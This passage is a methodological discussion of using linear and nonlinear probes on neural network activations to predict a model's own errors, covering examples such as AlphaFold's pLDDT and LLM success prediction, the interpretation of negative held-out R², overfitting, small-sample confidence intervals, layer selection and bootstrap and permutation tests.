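A nonlinear probe, usually a small network with one layer of hidden units known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), can find relations that a linear probe misses. Suppose one entry of the weather network's hidden state is −2 when the readings clearly indicate a cold day, 2 when they clearly indicate a warm one, and near 0 when they are ambiguous. The network's errors are then largest when the entry is near 0. If the days are spread symmetrically around 0, the best straight line for predicting the error from this entry is flat, and a linear probe on it has an R² of 0. An MLP could learn this hump-shaped relation, and so could ridge regression if the experimenter added the square of the entry as another input.

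An MLP has many more coefficients to fit. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a linear probe has 4,097 coefficients, while an MLP with 256 hidden units, the size that Lugoloobi and colleagues used, has about a million. One of their training sets contained 640 problems. Ridge regression also has a single best solution, given by the formula, whereas the result of training an MLP depends on its random starting weights, its learning rate and when training stops. When an MLP does badly, it can be hard to know whether the hidden state lacks the information or the training failed.

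A linear probe is the better starting point. If an MLP then does clearly better on the same test data, the hidden state contains information about the error that the linear probe misses. The baselines should also be fitted with an MLP, since an MLP on the hidden state might beat a linear baseline on the raw input only because it is more flexible. On MATH, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that linear probes outperformed MLPs on the validation data for both of the Qwen2.5-Math models whose layers they compared.

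### Errors that the activations already determine

Probes have scored highest when the error is a fixed function of the activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fitted probes to predict the squared norm of the difference between an activation and its sparse autoencoder reconstruction. It took about 247,000 activations from the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitted the probes on 150,000 of them and scored them on the other 97,000. Each activation had fewer than 5,000 entries, so there were enough examples to use ordinary least squares with no penalty.

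A linear probe can predict a squared quantity, which the paper explains by treating an activation as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. Suppose there are two features whose directions are at right angles, and when present, the first always has strength 2 and the second strength 3. The squared norm of the activation is 0 if neither is present, 4 for the first alone, 9 for the second alone and 13 for both. A probe with weight 2 on the first direction and 3 on the second outputs exactly the same four numbers. If a feature can appear at several strengths, or the directions overlap, the match is only approximate.

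On this account, the autoencoder's error consists largely of features it has not learned, and the probe adds up the ones that are present. Wider autoencoders, which have learned more features, had less predictable errors, as the account implies. The paper gives a range of 70 to 95 percent for all the autoencoders it tested, but its results were lower in the first few layers and dropped steeply in the last few.

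The paper also compared the full activation with simpler predictors: the token's identity, the activation's norm, the number of active features and the language model's loss. All four did much worse at most layers, but in the first few layers the token's identity predicted the error better than the activation did. A smaller autoencoder's error on a token, multiplied by a constant, also predicted a larger autoencoder's error on that token well.

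The probe decodes these autoencoder errors rather than anticipating them. The language model never computes the reconstruction or uses its error. The result is still a useful positive control because it shows that linear probes can reach a high R² on real activations when the error has no random component.

*Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception* studies recurrent networks that received a noisy version of each chord, as 12 numbers for the 12 pitch classes, and learned to output the clean chord. They were not trained to predict the next chord. After training, the experimenters froze the networks and fitted a second linear readout to predict the next chord from the hidden state. The probe's target was the signed error of this added readout, not of the networks' trained output. This error depends on new data, but the probe reads the hidden state after those data have arrived.

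They fitted ridge regressions to the hidden states from 70 compositions and tested them on 140 others. The three benchmarks were a constant, a regression on the current noisy chord, and a regression on the current and previous noisy chords. For the 64-unit network, the advantage over the last benchmark, which was the strictest, had a Cohen's d of 3.46. Cohen's d is the average advantage divided by its spread across compositions, so it measures how consistent the advantage was and cannot be converted into an R².

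The timing largely determines what the probe can find. The added readout was trained to minimise log loss on the earlier hidden state, so by the argument of the previous section, its signed errors should be almost uncorrelated with that state. Nearly everything the probe decodes must therefore depend on the chord that has just arrived. The new hidden state contains a cleaned-up estimate of that chord and probably some information about the earlier state, and a linear probe could subtract one from the other to estimate the error.

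If the probe beats a benchmark that covers two chords, the hidden state contains more than those two chords. The extra information could be a memory of earlier chords. A stricter benchmark would give the regression the previous hidden state and the new noisy chord as separate inputs. If this regression decoded the error as well as the probe, there would be little reason to think that the network itself had compared its prediction with the chord.

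The same study also measured how far the hidden state moved when a chord arrived. In one composition, the squared distance had a correlation of 0.85 with the squared prediction error, but a large change in the music increases both. After the experimenters controlled for the change in the chord, the average partial correlation for networks of 64 units was at most 0.29.

### The spread of a language model's forecasts

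A probe can predict something close to an expected error without using true values. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* gave Llama-2-7B series of 3 to 40 numbers written as text and sampled 100 continuations of each. The probe took the hidden state at the last token of the series, before the model had produced a digit, and predicted seven quantiles of the 100 samples. A quantile is a value below which a given share of the samples falls, so the 5 percent and 95 percent quantiles enclose the middle 90 percent.

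The probe was an MLP trained to predict the quantiles with the pinball loss, an asymmetric penalty. For the 95 percent quantile, a sample above the prediction adds 0.95 times its distance from the prediction to the loss, and a sample below adds 0.05 times its distance. The total loss is lowest when 95 percent of the samples lie below the prediction. On synthetic series of four scales, the predicted 90 percent intervals contained between 90.5 and 91.3 percent of the samples, and the 50 percent intervals contained between 48.2 and 52.7 percent.

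The intervals were less accurate on unfamiliar data. The researchers collected about 45,000 real sequences from 31 datasets, covering subjects such as births and air passengers. When the probe had trained on sequences from all of the datasets, its 90 percent intervals contained 88.5 percent of the samples in new sequences. The figure fell to 82.1 percent for datasets left out of the training data, and to 67.7 percent when the probe had trained only on synthetic series.

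All these percentages are of the model's own samples. Suppose the model's forecasts for a series lie between 13 and 15, and the next number is 20. A probe that outputs the interval from 13 to 15 describes the model's forecasts perfectly but gives no warning of an error of about 6. The probe for the model's mean forecast had learned to reproduce the model's forecasts, including their mistakes. When the researchers compared predictions with true values, this probe had a mean squared error of 0.0562, against 0.0555 for the model's actual mean.

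The spread may still be a good guide to the error if the model tends to be uncertain where it is also inaccurate. To test this, an experimenter would have to check whether wide intervals go with large errors. She would also need a baseline for the width, such as the scatter of the numbers in the series, since a noisy series probably leads to scattered forecasts. The study's simple baselines were for point forecasts. When predicting the model's mean forecast, the probe had a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for the average of the series and 0.087 for its last value.

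Reading the hidden state and running the probe took 0.034 seconds, while sampling one forecast took 1.59 seconds and sampling a hundred took 3.28 seconds.

### Success before the first token

Lugoloobi and colleagues come closest to an ideal error probe. Their probes predict the base network's own errors from its hidden state before the network has written any reasoning or answer. They used ridge regression to predict the success rate over repeated answers, and a correctness probe to predict whether the most common of five sampled answers was right. Their two baselines were the number of words in the problem and a regression on those words that gives more weight to rare ones.

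They calculated the rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates on 2,975 test problems from the AMC, another American competition. The linear probe's correlation was 0.64 for both Qwen2.5-Math models, compared with 0.47 for the word baseline. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's correlation fell as the reasoning effort rose, from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. The word baseline's correlation also fell, from 0.42 to 0.31 and 0.25. An MLP did worse than the linear probe at every level, with a correlation of only 0.11 at high effort.

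Part of this decline may come from the success rates the probe is trained to predict. Judged by its most common answer, the model solved 60 percent of the problems at low reasoning effort and 84 percent at high effort. Many of the measured success rates at high effort were therefore probably five out of five, which leaves less variation to predict. The word baseline's scores also fell, which fits this explanation because that baseline does not use the hidden states. The success rates are also noisy because they are based on only five samples per problem. Those for the Qwen models are based on 50, so the scores of the two model families are not directly comparable.

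For the yes-or-no target, the pattern looks different at first. The linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high, while the MLP's fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that extended reasoning leaves the information in the hidden states but makes it harder to decode linearly. The results for the three datasets behind the averages do not support this:

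| Test set | Problems | Linear, low effort | Linear, high effort | MLP, low effort | MLP, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.763 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.769 | 0.858 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

At high effort, the MLP beat the linear probe on the AIME but did worse on the two larger test sets. The model got 93.3 percent of the 30 AIME problems right, so it failed on two. An AUROC based on two failures and 28 successes compares 56 pairs, and moving one failed problem in the ranking can change it by up to 0.5. Much of the linear probe's decline also comes from the AIME. Without the AIME, its average falls from 0.81 to 0.77, and on MATH it does not fall at all.

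The evidence for a real decline is better on the AMC problems, where the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691 on a large test set. But the published MLP scores for the AMC are identical to the linear ones at all three levels, which looks like a copying error, so we can't use them to tell whether an MLP recovers what the linear probe loses. At most, these results support the claim that success on some kinds of problem becomes harder to predict from the prompt when the model reasons for longer. That would be unsurprising, since the outcome then depends more on reasoning that has not yet happened.

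The researchers used the probes' predictions to choose, for each MATH problem, among two small models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort, weighing predicted success against cost. With one setting, this method solved 91.7 percent of the problems at about a quarter of the cost of using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, which solved 92.0 percent.

### Networks trained to predict their own errors

Some networks have a built-in error predictor. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's network for predicting protein structures, gives each amino acid in its predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The lDDT score measures how well the predicted distances between an amino acid and its neighbours match those in the experimentally determined structure. pLDDT estimates this score for new proteins, which have no experimental structure to compare against.

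The score comes from a head, a small network attached to AlphaFold's last internal representation of each amino acid. The head was trained to predict the actual lDDT of AlphaFold's current prediction, which could be calculated because the true structure was available during training. The head closely resembles an error probe, except that AlphaFold was not frozen. The head's loss was part of the total training loss, so training also adjusted the layers below the head in ways that made the accuracy easier to predict.

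The reliability of pLDDT therefore cannot show that a network trained only to predict structures would also represent how accurate they are. It might, since the features that make a protein's structure hard to predict may also be useful for predicting it. To find out, a researcher could train the same network without the confidence loss, freeze it and fit a probe. She could also keep the confidence head but stop its loss from changing the layers below, so that the head becomes a nonlinear probe trained alongside the network. P(IK) has the same problem, because Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole language model to produce it.

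An experimenter who fits a probe to somebody else's network should therefore find out what the network's training rewarded. A probe on AlphaFold's last representation would probably predict the errors well, but mainly by recovering information that the confidence loss had trained the network to represent. The spread of Llama-2's forecasts is an intermediate case. The model wasn't trained to predict its own errors, but its ordinary training on log loss penalised probabilities that were too concentrated or too spread out, which directly encouraged it to represent how uncertain the next token is. The weather network was trained only to minimise its squared error, which didn't directly encourage it to represent uncertainty. If a probe predicts the size of that network's errors, the information is a by-product of learning to forecast.

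## What a negative held-out R² means

A probe fitted to the weather network may have an R² of −0.6 on the test days, which means it predicts worse than the constant guess. A probe can score this badly even when the hidden states contain a good deal of information about the size of the errors, so the score doesn't show that the information is missing.

### Which mean the probe has to beat

Let sᵢ be the size of the error on test day i, pᵢ the probe's prediction and c the constant guess. Held-out R² is

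R² = 1 − Σᵢ (sᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σᵢ (sᵢ − c)²

where both sums run over the test days. Two values of c are in use. scikit-learn's *r2_score*, a scoring function in a popular Python library, takes the mean of the test errors. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, compare the probe with a rival that also learned from the training data, so their c is the training mean. Theirs is the more realistic rival, since nobody knows the test mean in advance. No constant fits the test days better than their own mean, so a probe's R² is never higher with the test mean than with the training mean.

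The choice hardly matters for large random samples from the same source. The mean of 1,200 training days has an expected squared miss less than 0.1 percent above the variance of the errors. The choice matters more in cross-validation that averages R² over small folds. Suppose the target is Gaussian and a probe always guesses its true mean. With the test mean as c, the probe's R² would average −0.14 over folds of ten days and −0.5 over folds of five, because each fold's own mean fits that fold better than the true mean does. In simulations, Hawinkel and colleagues found that such averages were far too low for small samples. They recommend adding up the squared misses over all the folds before dividing.

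R² cannot be negative on the data used to fit the probe. Setting every coefficient to zero and the constant to the training mean gives an R² of 0, and least squares minimizes the sum of squared residuals, so its fit can't be worse than that. The same is true of ridge regression, because its squared residuals plus its penalty cannot exceed the squared residuals from predicting the mean. These arguments don't apply to held-out data, where R² can be negative.

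Held-out R² can be negative because, despite its name, it is not the square of a number. In an example from scikit-learn's documentation, the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 3, 2 and 1. The squared errors add up to 8, compared with 2 for always guessing the mean, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3. The squared correlation between the predictions and the true values is 1, since the correlation is −1.

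### Correlation, spread and level

Three properties of the predictions determine R² when c is the test mean. Let r be their correlation with the errors on the test days, a their standard deviation divided by that of the errors, and g the gap between the mean prediction and the mean error, measured in standard deviations of the errors. Expanding the squares gives

R² = 2ra − a² − g²

If the predictions correlate at 0.3 with the errors and have the same mean and standard deviation as the errors, R² is 0.6 − 1, or −0.4. If the experimenter shrinks every prediction towards the mean until the predictions' standard deviation is 0.3 times that of the errors, R² becomes 0.18 − 0.09, or 0.09. Shrinking does not change the correlation, so the predictions still contain the same information. For any positive correlation, R² is highest when the ratio of the two standard deviations equals the correlation,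 so good predictions vary less than the errors do.

A clearly positive r and an a above 2r indicate that the predictions have the wrong scale. To correct it, the experimenter can regress the errors on the predictions over the validation days and apply the fitted slope and constant to the test predictions. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) uses a more flexible correction when predicting how difficult examples will eventually be for a network. It sorts the predictions for a calibration set into 20 equally full bins, calculates the mean target in each bin, and replaces each test prediction with the mean of its bin. The paper calls the R² of these corrected predictions a calibrated R². Binning would also correct predictions that run in the wrong direction, like the 3, 2, 1 above, so a calibrated R² measures how much information the original predictions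 contain, not how accurate they are. The original R² should appear next to it.

### Too many coefficients for the data

Exaggerated predictions often come from overfitting. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, worked out how much ordinary least squares loses on new data when the inputs are Gaussian. Let d be the number of entries in the hidden state and n the number of training examples. If the target is a linear function of the entries plus noise of constant variance, the expected squared miss on a new example is the noise variance multiplied by (n − 1)/(n − d − 1). Write ρ² for the share of the target's variance that the linear function explains. The noise accounts for the remaining 1 − ρ², so

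expected R² ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ²)(n − 1)/(n − d − 1)

For a hidden state with 768 entries, this gives the first two columns of scores below. The other columns follow from the same assumptions, and the last also assumes that the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

| Training examples | Least squares, no signal | Least squares, ρ² = 0.2 | Correlation, ρ² = 0.2 | R² after ideal rescaling | Ridge with the best penalty |
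|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3.32 | −2.46 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | −0.62 | −0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With 2,000 examples, the probe's held-out R² is −0.30 even though the hidden states explain a fifth of the variance. By the formula, R² is positive only if n − 1 is greater than d/ρ², which here requires more than about 3,840 examples. If the hidden states explained only 5 percent of the variance, the probe would need more than 15,000. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the same condition for large n and d in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio.

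A wide gap between the training and test scores is the sign of overfitting. With 768 hidden-state entries, 1,000 examples and no signal, least squares has an average R² of about 0.77 on the training data. Its predictions for new examples are nearly twice as spread out as the errors it is trying to predict.

When there are fewer examples than entries, many sets of coefficients match the training data exactly, and least squares conventionally uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. The expected held-out R² falls steeply as n approaches d from either side. With no signal and 768 uncorrelated entries, it is about −0.15 for 100 examples and −1.9 for 500, so adding data makes the probe worse until n has passed 768. The results of Hastie and colleagues imply that least squares with fewer examples than entries never beats the constant guess if ρ² is 0.5 or less. Even if the hidden states explain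 80 percent of the variance, the probe has a negative R² for any number of examples between 576 and 960.

A ridge penalty remedies this. For uncorrelated entries, Hastie and colleagues prove that ridge regression with the best penalty does better than least squares at every ratio of entries to examples, and that for large samples cross-validation finds a penalty that is about as good. The best penalty can be large. In the table it is 3,072, in the earlier notation for ridge regression, so a search that stopped at 1,000 would miss it. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that try many variants of a prompt to get past a language model's safety training, searched penalties from 100 to a million.

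Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, ran into this problem when reading physical quantities, not errors, from the 768 internal numbers of TD-MPC2, a network that predicts the consequences of a simulated robot's actions. In a pilot, probes without a penalty had strongly negative R² on some of the quantities. A later comparison in the paper fitted its probes on 776 of 1,552 examples. If the pilot was of a similar size, it had almost exactly as many examples as internal numbers, which is the worst case for least squares. Vakalis standardised the internal numbers, chose a ridge penalty on held-out data and reported R² for every quantity. She also repeated one comparison using only the seven quantities that probes could read from both networks she studied with an R² of at least 0.7.

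The formula is only a rough guide for error probes because its assumptions rarely hold. Error sizes usually vary more on hard days than on easy ones, so the noise variance is not constant. In simulations with 100 examples and 50 correlated inputs, Rosset and Tibshirani found that the formula was very accurate for short-tailed inputs but gave values well below the true loss for long-tailed ones. But the entries of real hidden states tend to be strongly correlated, and if the signal lies in the few directions where the hidden states vary most, a probe may need far fewer examples than the table lists.

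### When the test errors are larger or smaller on average

A gap between the mean prediction and the mean test error can make R² negative without any overfitting. Suppose the errors average 2 degrees in the training months and 4 degrees in the test months, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees in both. A constant guess of 2 degrees is then one standard deviation below the test mean (g = 1), and its R² is −1. A g far from zero indicates this problem, and the correlation between predicted and actual errors is often still positive.

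The choice of c makes a large difference here. If c is the training mean, the constant guess of 2 degrees scores 0. A probe that predicts 4 degrees on every test day scores 0.5 if c is the training mean and 0 if c is the test mean. Its predictions reflect the greater difficulty of the test months but don't distinguish between days within them. The more useful score depends on whether the experimenter wants to detect hard seasons or hard days.

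Changing the scale of the target can also create a gap. If an experimenter fits the probe to the logarithm of the target and converts its predictions back into degrees, they will be too low on average. For Gaussian errors with the same spread every day, the best constant guess on the logarithmic scale has an R² of −0.20 after conversion to degrees. Multiplying the predictions by a constant calculated on the validation days removes the gap.

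No penalty can correct for a real difference between the training and test data. The training data should cover the test conditions, or the experimenter should report that the probe does not transfer. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe used the ten directions in which the hidden states varied most to estimate how deeply the brackets in a sequence were nested. Its R² was 0.08 on sequences like those in its training data, −3.25 on longer sequences and −1.88 on more deeply nested ones. The last two scores stayed negative with other numbers of directions and with ridge penalties from 1 to 1,000.

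The correlations were also lower on the unfamiliar sequences, so errors in scale or level do not fully explain the failure. The hidden states still contained useful information, because a different linear probe correctly identified the most recent bracket still open every time on all three test sets.

### Extreme predictions

One bad prediction can outweigh all the others and make R² negative. Suppose that over 100 test days, the squared misses add up to 100 for the constant guess and 70 for the probe, giving an R² of 0.3. Then on one of those days, a faulty sensor puts an extreme value into the hidden state, and the probe's prediction is 20 degrees too high. This adds about 400 to the probe's total, and R² drops to −3.7.

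An extreme error that the probe fails to predict adds about the same amount to the squared-error totals of the probe and the constant guess, which pulls R² towards zero. If the totals are 150 for the probe and 100 for the constant guess, R² is −0.5. A missed error of 30 degrees adds about 900 to each total, and R² rises to about −0.05. A probe can therefore score just below zero even if it does badly on nearly all days.

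To recognise either case, the experimenter can list the days that contribute most to each sum and calculate the rank correlation, which a single day barely affects. She can also limit the predictions to the range of errors in the training data, if she decides to before seeing the test score. If the target is the size of the error, raising negative predictions to zero is always safe, since this brings them closer to the true value.

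### Errors with nothing to predict

If the errors are purely random, the R² ceiling is 0, and a fitted probe will usually score a little below it. Tuning the penalty brings the score closer to 0 but cannot make it reliably positive.

R² can be even more negative when the error norm barely varies. The norm of independent errors at 100 stations, for example, has a coefficient of variation of only about 0.07, so a probe that always predicts 10 percent more than the mean norm has an R² of about −2.

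If the network's errors are identical on all test examples, the denominator of R² is zero and R² is undefined. By default, scikit-learn then returns 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for any others, however bad. A score of exactly 0 or 1 is a reason to check whether the target varied.

### What to report beside R²

A negative R² is hard to interpret by itself, so a paper should report it with r, a, g, the R² on the training data, and the R² after rescaling on validation data. Reporting r is better than reporting r², because squaring hides a negative correlation. Readers also need the number of training examples, the number of entries, the chosen penalty, the range of penalties searched, and the value used for c.

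How far predictions typically miss, in the target's own units, shows whether they are good enough for a practical purpose. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) distinguishes putting errors in the right order from predicting their size. It predicts the errors of a network that simulates physical systems, using a consistency check on the network's outputs rather than its hidden states. On 50 held-out simulations, its predictions were within a factor of 1.14 of the true error for 68 percent of the points and within a factor of 1.29 for 95 percent.

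An estimate of the ceiling on R² also helps. *Escaping Alignment* reports a best held-out R² of 0.67 for one of its models, compared with a ceiling of 0.90. At the embedding layer, where a token's hidden state depends only on the token itself, R² was zero in every model.

The experimenter can also shuffle the training errors among the training days, refit the probe and score it on the real test data. Repeating this many times shows how the procedure scores when the hidden states carry no information about the errors. Hawinkel and colleagues point out that the true R² is below zero in that case. In the table above, a least-squares probe with 2,000 examples would score about −0.62 on shuffled errors. A score of −0.30 on the real errors would then be evidence for a signal, despite being negative.

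### When a negative score supports "no linearly readable signal"

A score of −3 is weaker evidence than a score of −0.01 that the hidden states contain no signal about the errors. A ridge probe with a well-chosen penalty can make nearly constant predictions, so with no signal it should score close to zero. A strongly negative score means something else has gone wrong, such as overfitting, a shift in the data or an extreme prediction. The score is not evidence for or against a signal until the experimenter has found and corrected the fault.

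The evidence that the hidden states contain no signal about the errors is much stronger if a tuned ridge probe has a held-out R² of about zero, its predictions are almost uncorrelated with the errors, and the largest penalties work best. The training and test errors should also have similar distributions, and the highest achievable R² should be well above zero. The experimenter must then show that the procedure would have found a signal if there had been one.

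*Before the Choice* (2026) used such a positive control. It searched a language model's activations, which had 5,376 entries, for traces of continuations the model did not choose, and its main hypothesis failed. In a control task, the score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. Had they used only the smallest training set, the researchers would have badly underestimated what the probe could detect. They concluded that their method was sensitive to their specified controls, which does not guarantee that it would detect every kind of content.

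A good control for an error probe is a planted signal of known size. The experimenter adds a linear function of the hidden state to the recorded errors, scaled to explain, say, 5 percent of their variance, and repeats the whole procedure. She should test signals both in directions where the hidden states vary a lot and in directions where they vary little, because ridge regression shrinks signals in the low-variance directions more. If the probe misses the planted signal, it could also have missed a real one of the same size. With 768 uncorrelated entries and 2,000 examples, even the best ridge probe would have an expected R² of only 0.006 for a 5 percent signal, too small to distinguish from zero on an ordinary test set.

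Hawinkel and colleagues used a penalised regression to predict traits of 62 rapeseed plants from the activity of 5,000 genes. It predicted the width of one leaf with an R² of 0.72, so the method could find a strong signal even with 80 times as many inputs as plants. For the width of the root system, R² was −0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.31. This rules out a root signal as strong as the one for the leaf, but not a moderate one. Likewise, an experimenter who has passed all of these checks can say that no linear probe of this kind would explain more than a stated share of the variance at the layers and tokens she tested. The hidden states may still contain information about the errors in a nonlinear form.

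## How far a small test set can be trusted

Hawinkel and colleagues had only 62 plants, which is why their interval for the rapeseed roots was so wide. Many probing studies have test sets of about that size. Suppose a probe's predictions for 50 test days have a correlation of 0.32 with the actual errors. If the predictions also have the right level and scale, the R² is 0.10. To find which true correlations are compatible with this result, statisticians convert the correlation r into

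z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

Over repeated samples of n cases, z is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 0.33 and its standard deviation is 0.146, so the 95 percent interval for z runs from 0.04 to 0.61. This corresponds to correlations from about 0.04 to 0.55, so the probe might explain anywhere from almost none to 30 percent of the variance in the errors.

Power is the probability that a test detects a signal that exists. The table shows the power of a two-sided test of the correlation at the usual 5 percent level.

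| True R² | True correlation | Test cases for 80% power | Power with 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 390 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 155 | 34% |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 76 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 29 | 96% |

These counts include only test cases, and the probe also needs enough training data. The formulas assume Gaussian quantities. If a few huge errors dominate, the interval can be badly wrong, and the rank correlation is a safer choice. Hawinkel and colleagues provide a standard error for R², which an experimenter can use to test whether R² is above zero or whether two probes differ.

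Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 50 cases, a correlation must be at least 0.28 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.14, every significant positive result is at least double the true value.

### Error bars from repeated splits

Experimenters with little data often use cross-validation, so that every case serves as a test case. This makes better use of the cases but does not add any. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated classifiers that were right about 75 percent of the time and compared their cross-validated accuracy with their accuracy on 10,000 new cases. From these simulations and brain-imaging results, he suggests allowing for errors in the estimated accuracy of ±15 percentage points with 30 cases, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000.

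Many papers take their error bars from the spread of scores across splits, which makes the error bars much too small. The splits reuse the same cases, so their scores agree more closely than scores on new data would. In Varoquaux's simulations with 100 cases and 50 random splits, the spread implied an error of ±2.0 points, while the actual error was ±8.1.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a language model's code will pass the tests, using the model's hidden state at the end of each of 444 programming problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.881 ± 0.008, where the ±0.008 comes from 50 random splits of the same 444 problems. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUROC gives about ±0.03 for 178 passes and 266 failures. The probe does better than chance by either figure, but a rival probe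 that scored 0.86 would fall outside the narrower interval and inside the wider one.

### The best of many layers

Suppose an experimenter fits a probe to each of 32 layers, none of which contains any signal, and reports the highest correlation on 50 test cases. Without a signal, a correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), or 0.14. The largest of 32 independent Gaussian draws is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer averages about 0.30. In more than half of such searches, at least one layer exceeds the significance threshold of 0.28. With 500 test cases, the best layer would still average 0.09.

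The remedy is again to choose the layer without using the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing all 32 layers of a model by cross-validation within the training data. An experimenter with too little data for a separate test set can nest one cross-validation inside another, as Di Cicco did. He set aside 20 percent of the problems, chose the layer and the penalty by five-fold cross-validation on the other 80 percent, refitted the chosen probe on the same 80 percent, and scored it once on the problems he had set aside. He then repeated the procedure with new random splits. The result is a score for the procedure, since the chosen layer can differ between splits. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits.

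If she wants to test every layer on the test set, she can raise the correlation threshold instead. She divides the 5 percent significance level by 32, the number of layers, so a correlation on 50 cases has to exceed 0.43. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies a refined version of this correction to all the comparisons a user could make, including those the user doesn't report.

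Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, fitted probes to the layers of six networks that process EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Choosing the layer by its test score instead of its validation score raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the last layer only because it was chosen by test score. For one network, an intermediate layer's advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139 when the layer was chosen by validation score. The test set in that case contained 159 five-second recordings from four people. Not all of the difference is luck on the test set, because choosing by a small validation set can also lead to a layer that really is worse.

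The effect is usually smaller in language models because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. Each layer of a transformer, the usual architecture for these models, adds its output to the hidden state it receives. Probes on neighbouring layers therefore tend to do well by chance on the same cases. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.9, the best score among the 32 signal-free layers would average 0.09 instead of 0.30. But chance can still raise the scores of neighbouring layers together, so high scores on ten adjacent layers don't count as ten separate confirmations.

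Di Cicco's eight adjacent layers had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878, so it hardly mattered which one he chose. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared twelve evenly spaced layers, and picking the best one on the test folds raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation. Even so, nine of twelve models scored lower on a separate test split than in validation, and the largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236.

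### Cases that are not independent

A test set of 500 cases may contain only 50 problems, each in ten versions. If each problem has m versions and the scores of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent cases. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 500 cases give an average about as precise as 91 independent ones would. Scores for tokens in the same text are also correlated, so thousands of tokens from twenty articles may give little more precision than twenty independent cases.

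Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated how much grouped questions increase the standard error of scores for Anthropic's language models. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for the passages, so the test was as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but by only 10 percent for RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the correction is hard to guess, so experimenters need to calculate it.

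Like the earlier splits by month and by composition, splitting by problem keeps cases related to the test cases out of the training data, but it does not make the test cases independent. The experimenter must therefore also calculate the interval by problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

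### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary over new test sets by drawing many artificial test sets from the real one. To compare a probe with a baseline, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. She collects the held-out predictions of the probe and the baseline for every test case and sorts the cases into groups, such as problems or months.
2. She draws groups at random until she has as many as the test set contains. She draws with replacement, so some groups appear several times and others not at all. Each group brings all of its cases with it.
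3. She scores the probe and the baseline on this same resample and subtracts the baseline's score from the probe's.
4. She repeats the draw 10,000 times and sorts the differences. The middle 95 percent of them form the interval.

Scoring both predictors on the same resample cancels the sampling error they share when one score is subtracted from the other. For example, an unusually easy set of cases raises both scores and leaves the difference nearly unchanged. If each score has a standard error of 0.04 and their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 0.04. It would have a standard error of 0.057 if the predictors were scored on two separate test sets.

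*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* uses this method with 20,000 resamples and treats any 95 percent interval wider than 0.04 as too imprecise. This limit is useful because an interval that includes zero can mean either that the hidden states add very little or that the test set was too small to show what they add.

The resamples reuse predictions from already fitted probes, so the interval leaves out the variation that a different training sample would cause. It also does not correct for choosing the best layer on the test set.

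### The shuffled-label test

To turn the shuffling from the previous section into a significance test, the experimenter shuffles the training errors N times, refits the probe each time, and counts the k shuffles that score at least as high as the real data. The p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(N + 1)

The ones added to the numerator and denominator of p count the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. Jeon and colleagues ran this test on a simple baseline that recognises eight emotions from the strength of the EEG signal in five frequency bands. They shuffled the training labels 500 times for each of three splits. The shuffled fits scored about 0.12 on average, and the real ones scored between 0.168 and 0.220. No shuffled fit reached the real score in any split, so p was 1/501, or 0.002, for each.

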